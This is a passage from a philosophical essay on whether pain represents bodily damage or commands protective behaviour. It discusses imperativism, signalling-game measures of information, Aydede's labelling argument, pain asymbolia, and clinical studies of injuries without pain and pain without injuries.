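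Pain can continue after its command has been satisfied, which is a puzzle for the view that pains are commands. An ankle can keep aching while its owner lies in bed with no weight on it. Fulkerson, in a review of *What the Body Commands*, describes Klein's pains as standing commands. This seems to be the right answer, since a standing command stays in force while it is being obeyed, as a "No parking" sign does when the street is empty. It is less clear that this answer works for Martínez. On his view, pain commands a person not to have a disturbance, but someone whose arm hurts despite being perfectly healthy already lacks one. He could say that the command presupposes a disturbance, as Klein's order presupposes a door, but he would then need to explain why the arm should keep hurting once she knows there isn't one.

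It is also unclear why a command should hurt. Martínez thinks that painfulness simply is imperative content of the right kind. On his account, pain has "the caring built in", so a person in pain doesn't first learn about damage and then come to care about it. He contrasts this with Armstrong's theory, on which pain is unpleasant because perceiving a disturbance makes the person want that perception to stop. Martínez objects that someone's brain could be wired so that seeing her injured foot made her want the sight to end, without the sight being unpleasant in the way that pain is.

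A similar objection applies to Martínez, because we can imagine a state that commands us to end an injury but doesn't feel bad. Klein thinks such commands are common. Mild hunger, for example, moves people to eat without being unpleasant. In *Pain vs Suffering*, he separates pain, which motivates a person to protect her body, from suffering, which motivates her to get rid of the pain. But this leaves suffering unexplained, and Peter Carruthers notes in *On Valence* that Klein says he has no theory of the painfulness of pain. Bain argues in *The Imperative View of Pain* that imperative content can't constitute pain's unpleasantness or its power to motivate. Klein can't accept the claim about motivation, though he might accept the one about unpleasantness.

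The distinction between pain and suffering helps with Jacobson's question about painkillers. If the only command is to protect the tooth, taking an aspirin does nothing to obey it, so something else must explain why people take one. Klein can appeal to suffering. Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward instead argue that an unpleasant experience has the content "Less of this experience!", which taking an aspirin satisfies. But that command is about the experience, not the body, so a person could obey it completely while her tooth decayed.

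### Signals that describe and direct at once

Millikan calls signals that both describe and direct *pushmi-pullyu* representations, and according to Martínez she counts pains among them. Her account of commands parallels her account of descriptions. A signal's directive content is the result its consumer has the function of producing. The vervets' eagle call therefore describes an eagle and also directs them to look up, and a monkey that hears it doesn't need to work out what to do.

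A nociceptor's signal to the spinal cord could describe and direct at once, with a content such as "threat here, pull away". Martínez's hybrid view of pain differs because he thinks the descriptive and directive parts can be separated. He cites experiments on rats in which it took less morphine to reduce the affective side of pain than the sensory side. People with *pain asymbolia*, a rare condition that follows brain damage, say they feel pain but smile or laugh when doctors test them.

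Klein thinks that asymbolics don't care about their own bodies, so what their pains command doesn't matter to them. In *Grahek-Style Imperativism* (2023), Martínez objects that a signal can disrupt us even if we don't care what it is about, as a song stuck in our heads can, so indifference alone doesn't explain how easily asymbolics ignore their pain. He suggests that the brain starts with information about bodily damage and produces a command only after combining it with information about the person's goals and situation. On his account, brain damage in asymbolics has removed or disconnected this later stage. This fits the patients' reports well, though he presents it as a sketch. It also makes the difference between describing and directing a matter of degree, because a state can occur at any point in the processing between the skin and the muscles.

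### A signalling game for pain

Klein and Martínez also tried to measure how far a signal is a command. They used *signalling games*, in which a sender observes some condition and sends a signal, and a receiver chooses an act in response. They proposed that a signal is a command to the extent that many different conditions call for the same act, and a description to the extent that one condition calls for different acts in different circumstances.

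The following example is only an illustration. Suppose that four injuries are equally likely, and that the signal has two values:

| Injury | Signal | Protective act |
|---|---|---|
| Sprained ankle | 1 | Keep weight off the leg |
| Cut foot | 1 | Keep weight off the leg |
| Burnt palm | 2 | Keep the hand from contact |
| Cut finger | 2 | Keep the hand from contact |

The signal carries 1 bit of information about the animal's act and 1 bit about its injury. One bit is enough to determine which of two equally likely acts the animal will perform, but identifying which of four equally likely injuries it has takes 2 bits. The signal therefore settles the act completely but leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the injury.

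Martínez and Klein's own game, published in 2016, is about a nail. Campero (2024), in *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*, describes it as follows. The nail receives severe, mild or no mechanical stimulation, and it may or may not be inflamed. The sender, perhaps a nociceptor, has four messages. The receiver, perhaps the motor cortex, can protect the nail with any of four priorities. The best priority depends on the inflammation as well as the stimulation:

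| Stimulation | Best priority without inflammation | Best priority with inflammation |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | High | Very high |
| Mild | Low | High |
| None | None | Low |

The sender and receiver do best if there is one message for each priority. Suppose that the three levels of stimulation are equally likely and that the nail is inflamed half the time. The messages for "very high" and "none" then each occur one time in six, and the other two each occur one time in three. The receiver's act always matches the message, so the information that the message carries about the act is:

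2 × (1/6) × log₂ 6 + 2 × (1/3) × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.92 bits

For any given level of stimulation, two messages are equally likely, depending on the inflammation. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which message is sent, so the message carries only about 0.92 bits of information about the stimulation. Campero reports the conclusion that the messages are predominantly imperative, because they carry more information about the act than about the state of the world.

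This result depends on leaving inflammation out of "the state of the world". It is hard to see why we should, since inflammation is as much a fact about the nail as the pressure is. If we include it, there are six equally likely conditions, each of which produces one particular message. The message then carries 1.92 bits about the condition, the same as it carries about the act, so the gap disappears. We could restore the gap by comparing proportions, as in the illustration, because the message removes all of the uncertainty about the act but only about 74% of the uncertainty about the six conditions (1.92 of 2.58 bits). But Bain or Gray could then say that the message describes the threat to the nail on a four-level scale. The message removes all of the uncertainty about the level of threat, so the comparison no longer favours a command.

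Martínez and Barlassina, in *The informational profile of valence* (2026), use the same kind of comparison to argue that all pleasant and unpleasant states have imperative content. They think a view like Bain's needs its own account of how states come to represent value, and that nobody has given one. They present their principles as fallible evidence of which kind of content a state has, and take no position on whether carrying information is enough for content. That limit is sensible, because a signal in a game like this might cause what the receiver does without having any content.

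### Commands and triggers

Martínez reverses Tye's tracking definition to explain where imperative content comes from. On his version, a state has the imperative content that F if it helps to bring about F under optimal conditions. He offers this as a simplification that needs refining, but as it stands, far too many states would qualify as commands. Shivering would be a command to get warm, because it helps to warm the body under optimal conditions, and the heart's contractions would be a command to distribute oxygen.

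Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, applies Ramsey's challenge to directive states, meaning states that shape what a system does. She calls a state that reliably causes one specific behaviour a *trigger*, and treats it as the counterpart of Ramsey's receptor. Her main example of a trigger is the heart, which she borrows from the philosopher Carolyn Price. Nobody thinks that the heart tells the blood to carry oxygen round the body. A motor neuron in the spinal cord is another trigger, because its firing makes a muscle contract without commanding it to.

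On Ward's test, a directive state is a representation if and only if it can help to bring about its outcome through different behaviours, because that is when mentioning content helps to explain what happens. If a state always produces the same movement, we can explain the movement by saying that the state caused it. But activity in a monkey's premotor cortex can lead the monkey to grasp an object with different fingers, or from a different starting position, depending on the object. These movements have little in common except that they end in a grasp, so we explain more by saying that the activity represents grasping. Similarly, a person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. The heart fails this test because it can move nutrients round the body only by contracting, and the motor neuron fails because it can make the muscle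 contract only by releasing a neurotransmitter.

Ward adds that the state's contribution must be *specific*, roughly meaning that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. Parts of the cerebellum help a person keep her balance, which she needs to throw a ball, but their activity doesn't represent throwing. The state needs only the ability to work through different behaviours. A state that has always produced a grasp in the same way still qualifies if it would have produced it with other fingers after an injury.

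Price had proposed a different test. On one reading, she thinks we need directive content to explain a movement when it has different functions on different occasions. For example, someone may raise an arm to greet a friend or to keep the sun out of her eyes. Ward objects that this test ignores what happens inside the system. A bacterium may whip its flagellum sometimes to escape danger and sometimes to find food, but its insides could still be too simple to contain a command.

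On another reading, Price also requires that different states cause the movement when it has different functions. This avoids the problem with the bacterium, but it rules out any behaviour whose function never changes. Suppose an animal has a navigational system that always takes it back to its birthplace to mate. Price denies that this system represents a goal. Ward thinks it could, if one of the system's states made the animal swim in water and fly in the air. I think Ward is right, because an animal with only one goal could pursue it very flexibly.

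### Objections to Ward's test

Almost any state can pass the test if we divide behaviours finely enough. A motor neuron meets its muscle at many junctions, and releasing neurotransmitter at one junction could count as a different behaviour from releasing it at another. A heart could count as doing something different at 80 beats a minute and at 90. Ward suggests two replies, without claiming that either is complete:

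- Scientists' explanatory aims could determine which differences matter. The drawback is that a state might then be a representation for the purposes of one explanation and not for those of another.
- Two behaviours could count as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them as different. But we would then need an account of what it is to treat them differently, and this might turn out to be circular.

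She also points out that other tests have the same problem. Burge's test of perceptual constancy requires different patterns of stimulation to produce the same perception, and moving an object a millimetre further away changes the pattern slightly.

Another objection is that Ward seems to contradict Martínez and Klein. They think that a state is more of a command the more closely it is tied to behaviour, while she requires it to be separable from any particular behaviour. Ward answers that they assume the state is a representation and ask which kind it is, whereas she asks what makes it a representation. If being tied to behaviour were enough, the heart would easily count as a representation. She adds that the two views might agree if the state were tied to a result that the system can reach in different ways.

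In the illustration with four injuries, suppose the animal has four equally likely ways to keep weight off a leg and four to keep a hand from contact. The signal then provides only 1 of the 3 bits needed to specify the animal's exact movement, a smaller share than it provides of the information about the injury. If we measure information about movements, the flexibility that makes the signal a representation on Ward's test also makes it look less like a command. To avoid this, we have to measure information about the result, such as keeping weight off the leg.

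A third objection is that Ward's test would rule out many of the "motor commands" neuroscientists talk about. Ward accepts this, but she thinks neuroscientists use the word "represent" too freely anyway.

### The withdrawal reflex and the sprained ankle

Ward does not discuss pain, so this application of her test is my own. In a withdrawal reflex, nociceptors fire, the signal reaches the spinal cord, and the arm bends away from a hot pan. If the signal can only make the arm bend, it is a trigger. To find out, we could put the heat on the other side of the hand, so that bending the arm pushed the hand into it. A fixed reflex would bend the arm anyway. If the spinal cord straightened the arm instead, or used other muscles when something blocked the usual ones, there would be a case that the signal represented getting the hand away. The test therefore allows for commands in the spinal cord,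 but it requires more evidence for them than the hand jerking back.

Guarding a sprained ankle passes the test much more easily. A woman with a sprain may limp, hop, lean on the banister, borrow a crutch or ask someone else to answer the door. All of these keep weight off the ankle, and she could probably find another way to do so if we took the crutch away. Her pain also seems to make a specific contribution, since she puts less weight on the ankle when it hurts more. So if the pain is a directive state in its own right, it is a good candidate for a representation, and its content is closer to Klein's command than to Martínez's, because keeping weight off the ankle is the result her actions share.

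But a description could lead to the same behaviour if she also had a suitable desire. Tye could say that the pain represents damage to her ankle, and that her desire for the ankle to heal makes her look for ways to rest it. Klein would reply that the pain moves her directly, whatever else she wants. Suppose she has bet a friend that she can cross the room without limping, cares more about the money than about her ankle, and still limps. Her desire for the ankle to heal doesn't seem to explain the limp, which is some evidence for Klein. The evidence would be stronger if we could rule out that she limps just because walking normally feels awful, which could be true even if the feeling had no content.

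## Pain as a feeling with no content

Most philosophers before Armstrong and Pitcher thought that no pains have content. On their view, a pain can make a woman limp just by feeling awful, without being about her ankle. Pains have causes, usually injuries, and they are useful because they get people to rest or see a dentist. Doctors since Galen have used pains to diagnose disease, but on this view a pain is only a natural sign of injury, as spots are a sign of measles.

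Colin McGinn defended the view in 1982, in a passage that Aydede quotes in *Pain: Perception or Introspection?*. McGinn wrote that we distinguish a visual experience from what it is an experience of, but make no such distinction for pains. Someone who sees a lemon can describe the lemon or how it looks to her, while someone with a toothache seems to have only the ache to describe. McGinn concluded that pains "have no such representational content".

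### Whether anyone can hallucinate a pain

A related argument starts from the difference between appearance and reality. A wax apple can look exactly like a real one, but a state that feels exactly like pain is pain. Saul Kripke made this point in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: we pick out pain by its "immediate phenomenological quality", meaning how it feels, so anything that feels that way is pain. The argument against perceptual theories then runs as follows:

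1. In perception, how a thing appears can always differ from how it is.
2. How a pain appears can't differ from how it is.
3. So feeling a pain is not perceiving something.

Park (2017), in *Pain, Perception, and the Appearance-Reality Distinction*, replies that a pain should be compared with the visual experience of an apple, not with the apple itself. Like a pain, a visual experience can't differ from how it seems to the person having it. The apple should be compared with bodily damage, and a body part can feel damaged when it isn't, as in phantom limb pain.

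This reply succeeds. The argument shows that a pain is not the thing a person in pain perceives, but Armstrong and Pitcher had already said that it is the experience of perceiving that thing. Pain can therefore have content even if there are no hallucinated pains.

But Park's reply doesn't explain how people talk about where their pains are. Someone who says there is an apple on the table takes it back when she learns that she was hallucinating. The man whose heart trouble causes pain in his left arm has no reason to take back his report when a doctor tells him that nothing is wrong with the arm, because he does have pain there. The most detailed argument against content, by Murat Aydede, relies on this difference.

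### The labelling argument

Aydede (2009), in *Is Feeling Pain the Perception of Something?*, calls this the "argument from focus". The argument depends on the idea of *labelling*. When a person looks at a ripe tomato, she applies the concept "red" directly to the tomato, without working anything out. Whether her judgement is true depends on the tomato. If she applies "red" in the same way to a white wall under a red lamp, she has mislabelled the wall.

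Aydede (2024), in *Is Pain Representational?*, restates the argument as an attack on strong representationalism. Slightly simplified, it has two premises:

1. The experiences of a given sense represent certain basic properties only if they directly give people concepts for labelling things as having those properties.
2. The concepts that pain experiences give people, such as "hurts" and "aches", don't label any condition of the body.

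It follows that pain experiences don't represent any condition of the body. If Aydede is right, pain is a counterexample to strong representationalism.

The first premise is based on the idea that content should not be a mystery. What an experience represents must be related to what a creature can learn from it and then use in thought or action. If people could never apply what they learned from an experience to the thing it was supposedly about, Aydede sees no reason to say it was about that thing.

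He supports the second premise with a variant of the thought experiment about John's thigh. John comes back from a run with a pain in his toe, but the toe is healthy and the problem is in his lower spine. John still speaks truly when he says he has a pain in his toe, so whether the concept of pain applies depends on the feeling, not on the state of the toe.

Aydede and Adam Shriver have also collected nearly 300 responses from pain scientists and clinicians since 2015. They found no evidence that any of them equate a pain in a body part with a physical disturbance there. Aydede says Alex Byrne is the only philosopher who has done so, but Aydede's own entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia also lists Natika Newton, Christopher Hill, and Lynn Stephens and George Graham. These philosophers are a small minority even among perceptual theorists.

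Aydede compares sensory experiences to a marine chart, where a position on the paper picks out a place on a lake and the marks at that position attribute a depth or a submerged rock to the place. On the account he prefers, a pain in the elbow picks out the elbow but attributes no real property to it. He compares this to an alchemist's apprentice who points at steam and says "this is phlogiston". The apprentice picks out the steam but doesn't describe it, because there is no such property as being phlogiston. A pain likewise doesn't describe the body part it picks out, so it can't describe it inaccurately. It can still fail to pick anything out, as when the limb is missing.

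Aydede argues only that pain has no *descriptive* content. In the 2024 paper, he sets aside imperativism, the view that pain is a command. Anyone who wants to show that pain has no content at all must also reject imperativism.

### Whether pain words ever label damage

Park objects to the evidence for the second premise. He denies that people always withdraw ordinary perceptual reports when the facts turn out to be different. In one of his examples, Sylvia may go on insisting that she smells carrot lasagne even though there is none nearby, only a spaghetti restaurant. Likewise, someone who thinks a wine tastes of strawberries need not withdraw the claim because a friend tastes peaches.

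Park also thinks people sometimes withdraw reports of pain. In an example he borrows from Dorit Bar-On, a nervous patient winces as the dentist puts an instrument in his mouth, and thinks his tooth hurts. When the dentist explains that she hasn't touched a tooth yet, the patient may admit that he was only afraid.

The dentist example doesn't help Park, because the patient changes his mind about what he *felt*, not about the condition of his tooth. If he had really been in pain and the tooth had turned out to be healthy, he would have had no reason to take anything back. The lasagne example is better, because it suggests the contrast with pain is less sharp for smell than for sight. But Sylvia would still withdraw the claim that there was lasagne nearby, and Aydede's point is that pain reports never seem to involve such a claim.

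Surveys give Park stronger support. He reports a study by Kevin Reuter and colleagues (2014) in which more than half the participants said that a person taking an antidepressant with strange side effects could hallucinate a pain. When the researchers asked each participant about only one sense, 64.5% accepted hallucinated pains. Aydede answers that the everyday concept of pain has a bodily strand as well as an experiential one, and that a survey can bring out either, depending on its wording. That is plausible, but it makes it hard to accept his claim that the evidence for his premise is "decisive". His own survey of pain scientists and clinicians also has a weakness, since their answers may partly reflect their training. They know the IASP definition, which for decades came with a note warning against tying pain to its stimulus.

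Tye can accept most of what Aydede says about John. On his view, John's report is true because it is about his experience, while the experience is false because it represents damage in a healthy toe. In a reply that Aydede quotes, Tye adds that damage counts as pain only when a pain experience represents it, so a world with no one to feel it could contain damage but no pain. Aydede objects that this leaves people with a concept for felt damage that they never apply to damage. They could use it only to express what their experiences represent, which would make it unlike "red" and all other concepts that come from the senses.

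Defenders of content have suggested several reasons why people might talk about the experience instead of the condition of their body. Park thinks ordinary people often don't know what is wrong with them. A stabbing pain in the chest could come from the heart or from a strained muscle, so they mention the pain. When they do know, as after a long hike, they say they can feel their sore muscles. Others say pain is so awful that it draws attention to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. Tastes can be disgusting too, yet people call the food bitter, not their experience of it. Tickles can be neither pleasant nor unpleasant, yet people use "tickle" for the feeling.

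Strong representationalists have a further difficulty with the appeal to pain's awfulness. Aydede points out that if this awfulness consists in representing damage as bad, it should draw a person's attention to the damage rather than to the experience.

### Whether content requires labels

The first premise is the weaker one. Aydede says a full defence of it is beyond the scope of his paper, and the support he does offer seems to justify only a less demanding premise. If content depends on what a creature can use an experience for, then pain is a good candidate for having it. Pain lets people favour one ankle, keep a burnt hand out of hot water and notice that a wound is getting worse. They can do all this without labelling anything as damaged.

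Aydede could reply that he requires very little conceptual ability. In a note to the 2009 paper, he allows that any vertebrate that can learn from reward and punishment could have enough. But a rat that learns to keep an injured paw off a rough floor seems to respond to the condition of its paw by means of its pain. If a nerve injury elsewhere made it guard a healthy paw, we could say either that it was wrong about the paw or that it was responding correctly to a feeling, and its behaviour would fit both descriptions. Aydede can point to what people say about John's toe, but there is nothing comparable for the rat.

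On behalf of his opponents, Aydede describes a case that makes the first premise look doubtful. Suppose that seeing red became a horrible experience. People might then start to use "red" for the experience instead of for the colour of walls, and say truly that they saw red on a wall even when the wall was white. This change in how people spoke seems unlikely to stop their visual experiences from being about the colours of things. Aydede isn't sure that the story makes sense, but he doesn't identify anything incoherent in it.

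David Chalmers raised a similar worry, that the difference between "see" and "feel" might be only a matter of words. We could invent a sense of "feel" on which nobody feels a pain unless there is damage, and a sense of "see" on which people can see apples that aren't there. Aydede replies that our actual words reflect what we need from our senses, and that we evidently need something different from pain than from sight. This may well be true, but it supports his claim that feeling pain isn't perception better than it supports the claim that pain has no content, since a state can have content without being perceptual.

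Another way to defend the claim that pain has content is to say that pain represents a quality that nothing in the body ever has. Chalmers and Adam Pautz have defended views of this kind about other experiences, such as colour experiences. On such a view, a tomato never has the pure redness that we seem to see, but it is still loosely true that the tomato is red, because its surface reflects light in the way that normally causes such experiences. Aydede argues that this can't be extended to pain. If John feels pain in his toe because of a problem in his spine, nothing in his toe is of the kind that normally causes pain, so it would not be even loosely true that he has a pain there. The view therefore implies that people with referred pain are wrong about where it hurts.

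The labelling argument therefore gives good reason to think that reports of pain are not reports of damage. It shows that pain itself has no descriptive content only if we accept the first premise, and we have little reason to accept it.

### Detecting, feeling and minding

If pain is just a feeling, it might seem obvious that the feeling is a bad one. Some patients, however, say that they are in pain and that it doesn't bother them. Their cases suggest that detecting a harmful stimulus, feeling pain and minding the pain are separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes three groups of patients, whom philosophers often run together:

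| Patients | Do they report pain? | Reaction to a pinprick or small burn | Long-lasting pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born insensitive to pain | No | No sign of pain | None reported |
| After a leucotomy, or on morphine | Yes | Normal | Still present, but they say it doesn't bother them |
| With pain asymbolia | Yes | Little or none | Unclear |

In the first group, the body can fail to detect harmful stimuli. Park cites a review which found that these people have none, or far fewer than normal, of at least one kind of nerve fibre that responds to such stimuli. People in the second group feel pain but don't mind it, at least when it is chronic, though they may still feel its unpleasantness. Asymbolia is the most puzzling condition, because the patients don't seem to mind even a sudden burn.

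Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988), in *Asymbolia for pain*, described six patients with damage to one side of the brain, five after a stroke and one after a head injury. None had lost basic sensation. All six failed to pull away from painful stimuli on any part of the body, and their emotional responses were absent or inadequate. They also failed to react to threatening gestures, and five did not react to verbal threats. They seemed unconcerned about this and unable to learn to escape or protect themselves.

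The philosopher Nikola Grahek thought that patients with asymbolia feel pain without any of the reactions that normally accompany it. In a book that Martínez discusses, he called this pain a "blunt, fleshless, inert sensation pointing to nothing beyond itself". If he was right, these patients feel a pain that has no content. He argued that a pain that represented damage would move them to do something about it, but they smile or laugh instead.

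A person can receive information without caring about it, so asymbolics' indifference to their pain doesn't show that the pain carries no information. Martínez gives the example of a text message about the theft of a stranger's bicycle, which most people would understand but ignore. Grahek also believed that asymbolics can recognise where a harmful stimulus is, how strong it is and what kind it is. If so, their pain still carries a good deal of information about the body. This doesn't prove that the pain has content, but it makes asymbolia a poor example of a sensation without content.

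In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein argues that the patients are indifferent to their own bodies. This explains why they also ignore threats, which Grahek's account does not, since a person who had lost only the unpleasantness of pain should still flinch from a raised fist. But if the patients' pain feels as bad as ever, as Klein's account implies, it is harder to understand why they say it doesn't bother them. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Pain Isn't Painful* raises this difficulty for any account that treats asymbolic pain as unpleasant. The two explanations can be combined, since the patients' pain may no longer be unpleasant because they no longer care about their bodies.

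Others doubt that the patients are in pain at all. Griffith and Kind, in *Pain asymbolia is not pain*, reject the standard interpretation, on which asymbolics feel a pain that lacks some component. Martínez suggests that patients might still call the sensation pain because, before the brain damage, they had it only as part of ordinary, painful pain. Duval and Klein (2025) reply in *Pain asymbolia is probably still pain* that Griffith and Kind's reasons are relatively weak, and that settling the dispute requires first deciding how to classify asymbolia as a neurological condition. Klein and Duval (2023), in *Is pain asymbolia a deficit or a syndrome?*, trace the disagreement about whether it is a specific deficit or part of something broader to an old split between German and French neurology.

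These patients are also a problem for the claim that people can't be wrong about being in pain. Daniel Dennett argued in 1978 that our ordinary concept of pain includes both this claim and the claim that pain is always awful. The two claims can't both be true of a patient who sincerely reports a pain that isn't awful, and Dennett concluded that nothing fits the ordinary concept. Most philosophers would rather give up the claim that all pain is awful. Those who deny that asymbolics are in pain can keep that claim, but they have to accept that a sincere and alert person can call something pain when it isn't. If they are right, the second premise of the appearance and reality argument is false.

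In an experiment by Siri Leknes and colleagues (2013), healthy volunteers who expected intense heat sometimes received heat they had earlier rated as moderately painful, and now rated it as pleasant. Peter Carruthers took this to be a case of pleasant pain, while Park argues that it wasn't pain, because the scale ran from "very painful" to "very pleasant". But volunteers couldn't rate the heat as both painful and pleasant on that scale, so the ratings don't show whether Carruthers or Park is right.

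### Content, suffering and moral concern

Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. If pain can hurt without being about anything, we can't answer his question by checking whether an animal's internal states have content, because an animal might suffer badly without having any state that is about damage.

Finding that an animal's internal state has content would not show that the animal suffers. A woman can learn from a hospital letter exactly where and how badly she has broken her foot, but reading the letter doesn't hurt. Strong representationalists accept this, which is why Tye holds that a content is felt only if it is poised to affect what a creature wants.

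For Tye, a pain's awfulness is part of its content, so a state with no content can't be awful. He can still accept that phantom pain and chronic pain in a healthy back are awful, because on his view they have content that is false. Whether he is right matters only for states with no content at all. In a case adapted from a story of Donald Davidson's, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a burnt and screaming woman comes into existence by chance. The copy has no history of selection or development, so on Cutter and Tye's 2011 definition none of her states would have content, and on Tye's view she would feel nothing. Yet most people would think she was in pain and give her a painkiller. Tye could revise the definition so that it depends only on how her body works now, but he would then have to explain what makes some of the ways it works the proper ones.

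Those who deny that pain has content must still explain why it hurts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Aydede and Matthew Fulkerson think that its unpleasantness lies in how the brain processes information from the body, particularly in how this processing affects what a creature learns and is motivated to do. On that account, those effects would be evidence of suffering whether or not the state behind them represented anything. One can still ask why such processing should feel like anything, but the same question arises for Tye's view that the feeling is a kind of content.

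The two main candidates for what makes pain a moral concern are its unpleasantness and the fact that people mind it. These usually go together, but a patient who is cheerful after a leucotomy may have one without the other. Suppose she still feels the unpleasantness of her chronic pain but no longer minds it. If Cutter and Tye are right that pain is bad for people because they want not to have it, the operation has removed what was bad about it. But if Bain is right that unpleasantness is bad in itself, she is still badly off, even if she says otherwise. All three philosophers think that her pain represents damage, so their disagreement isn't about content.

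If Grahek was right, the pain of people with pain asymbolia is neither unpleasant nor unwelcome, so there is no reason to relieve it, although they still need protection from injury. A doctor with only one dose of painkiller should give it to a man in agony from a foot he lost years ago rather than to an asymbolic with a broken wrist, even though the asymbolic's pain is the better guide to an injury. Tye and Aydede could agree on this, though Tye would say that the man's agony consists in a false representation of his foot, and Aydede would say that it doesn't represent anything as being wrong with him.

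## Whether the job of pain is to inform: the evidence

Tye's definition requires pain to track damage under optimal conditions, and Dretske's account requires pain to have the function of indicating it. Casser thinks both rely on the assumption that the job of pain is to inform an animal about damage to its body. He argues this assumption is mistaken, partly because doctors have found many patients with injuries but no pain, and many with pain but no injury.

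Pain clearly does something important. A woman known as Miss C., who could not feel pain, bit off the tip of her tongue and got third-degree burns from kneeling on a hot radiator. Because awkward ways of sitting, standing and sleeping never hurt her, she also kept straining her knees, hips and spine until the joints degenerated and became infected, and she died at 29. Her case doesn't show whether pain's job is to inform, because she lacked both information about the strain on her joints and the urge to shift her weight, and either lack could explain what happened to her.

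### Injury without pain

In *Pain in men wounded in battle* (1946), the American army doctor Henry Beecher reported questioning 215 seriously wounded men in Italy during the Second World War. He took consecutive cases where he could. Each man had one of five kinds of wound: extensive damage to soft tissue, a compound fracture of a long bone, or a penetrating wound of the head, chest or abdomen. All were mentally clear and none was in shock when Beecher questioned them.

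Bourke (2014), in *Pain Sensitivity*, summarises the results. A third of the men said they felt no pain, and another quarter felt only slight pain. Three quarters asked for no pain relief, although the question reminded them that they could have some. (Casser cites a later book by Beecher in which one soldier in three asked for morphine.) Nearly half the men with abdominal wounds said their pain was bad, compared with 12% of those with chest wounds and 7% of those with head wounds.

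The men could still feel other pain. Beecher noticed that a badly wounded man who denied any pain from his wound would still protest loudly if someone was clumsy with a needle. He suggested that the strong emotions of combat might block the pain, or that the men were relieved because a wound got them out of danger and into hospital, whereas for a civilian an accident is only the start of the trouble.

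Relief can't be the whole explanation, because civilians have painless injuries too. In 1982 Ronald Melzack and colleagues published interviews with patients at the emergency clinic of the Montreal General Hospital, whose injuries ranged from small cuts to fractures and amputated fingers. Of 138 patients, 51 (37%) said they had felt no pain at the time of injury. (Casser gives the total as 182, but 51 of 182 is 28%, not 37%.) Melzack also described a machine shop foreman who said "Well, there goes my holiday" after losing a foot in an accident, and who felt no pain.

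Pain often begins well after an injury. Peter Carlen and colleagues studied Israeli soldiers who had lost limbs in the Yom Kippur War of 1973. According to Casser, most of them said the injury was painless at first, and the pain began up to nine hours later. They knew what had happened to them. Some were angry or sad, some felt guilty about letting down their comrades, and some were surprised that it didn't hurt.

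Beecher's men described what they were feeling when he questioned them, but the amputees and the Montreal patients were remembering the moment of injury. Wright (2014), in *A Solution to the Problems of Pain*, warns against reading too much into such memories. People who injure themselves playing sport often remember a thump or a crack but no pain. Perhaps they had a sensation they would have called pain if they had attended to it, but hardly noticed it because it wasn't unpleasant. These reports are good evidence that severe injuries often fail to hurt in the usual way, but weaker evidence that no information about the injury reached the brain.

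Wright also points out that most tissue damage doesn't hurt most of the time. A sprain takes weeks to heal, but it hurts only now and then. Wright, who worked as a physiotherapist for twenty years, describes a woman with a sprained ankle who has been watching television for two hours without pain. When she stands up, putting even a little weight on the foot hurts a lot. She limps around the room, and after about six minutes the ankle is only mildly uncomfortable, although it now bears most of her weight. She sits down, and when the telephone rings and she stands up again, it hardly hurts.

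The damage to her ligaments stays the same throughout, so her pain isn't tracking how bad the damage is. Gray's account would suggest that it tracks the pressure on the ankle, but the pressure rises while the pain falls. Gray could say that the ankle can bear more once it has warmed up. That may be true, but he would need evidence other than the reduced pain.

### Pain without injury

Bourke retells a story from the 1880s about a butcher who slipped while hanging up a large piece of meat and got caught on the hook. The hook went through his coat and missed his arm, but he was pale, said he was in agony, and cried out as someone cut away his sleeve. This is only a second-hand anecdote, but Casser reports that in most cases of lower back pain, doctors find no damage that could be responsible, even after extensive examination. Other pains persist after an injury has fully healed.

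Coninx (2021), in *Strong representationalism and bodily sensations*, argues that pains without damage are far too common to count as rare mistakes. She allows pain to represent *potential* damage as well as actual damage, so she doesn't count the pain of a hand too near a flame as a mistake. She also ignores injuries that don't hurt, on the grounds that a pain can be inaccurate only if it occurs. Even so, she finds a large number of mismatches:

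- Persistent pain affects about 20% of people, and many of them have changes in their nerves or brain but no damage where it hurts. By comparison, about 10% of people have chronic tinnitus, in which they hear a sound that isn't there.
- Muscles hurt during exercise long before there is any danger of damaging them. Scientists used to attribute the soreness that comes a day or two later to damage or inflammation, but it can occur without either.
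- Pain from an internal organ often spreads over a wide area when its source is small, such as an inflamed appendix.
- The intensity of a pain depends on much besides the injury. Anxiety increases it, while the support of loved ones and the sight of one's own body reduce it.

The 20% figure covers everyone with persistent pain, including people whose joints are damaged, so it doesn't measure how many pains are false. Coninx admits that nobody has the statistics to work out that number. Hospitals don't record minor injuries such as paper cuts, and people can't always tell whether a pain comes from damage.

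A defender of the view that pain represents damage could say that a pain across the whole abdomen is accurate as long as the inflamed appendix is somewhere inside the area that hurts. Coninx replies that someone who hurt all over would then be accurately representing a cut on one fingertip. This seems right, though it shows only that the defender must limit how vague an accurate pain can be. The effects of anxiety and company on how intense a pain is are harder to explain away, because they occur in nearly every pain.

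### How the brainstem turns pain up and down

Most of these mismatches have a known kind of mechanism. In 1965 Melzack and Patrick Wall proposed that the dorsal horns, the parts of the spinal cord where signals from nociceptors arrive, contain a kind of gate that can let more or less of the incoming activity through to the brain. Their *gate control theory* changed pain research, and later work confirmed that the nervous system modifies pain signals at several stages. The best-known route runs through the brainstem:

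1. Signals from an injured foot arrive in the dorsal horn, and some of them continue up to the brainstem.
2. A region of the brainstem called the periaqueductal grey combines them with signals from higher regions, including the hypothalamus and the limbic forebrain, which reflect the animal's wider situation.
3. The periaqueductal grey acts on a second region lower down, the rostral ventromedial medulla, which sends signals back to the spinal cord.
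4. These signals either damp or amplify the next signals from the foot.

Pain researchers generally think that damping and amplifying pain are both useful. Damping helps an animal escape a predator without being distracted by an injured foot. Amplifying the pain makes the animal rest once it is safe. So the same wound may hurt a great deal or not at all, depending on the animal's situation.

### Filters and gates

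Casser asks why a system whose job was to provide information about damage would have special machinery for suppressing that information. He does not argue that pain is too unreliable to have the job of informing, since he accepts that a trait can have a job and do it badly.

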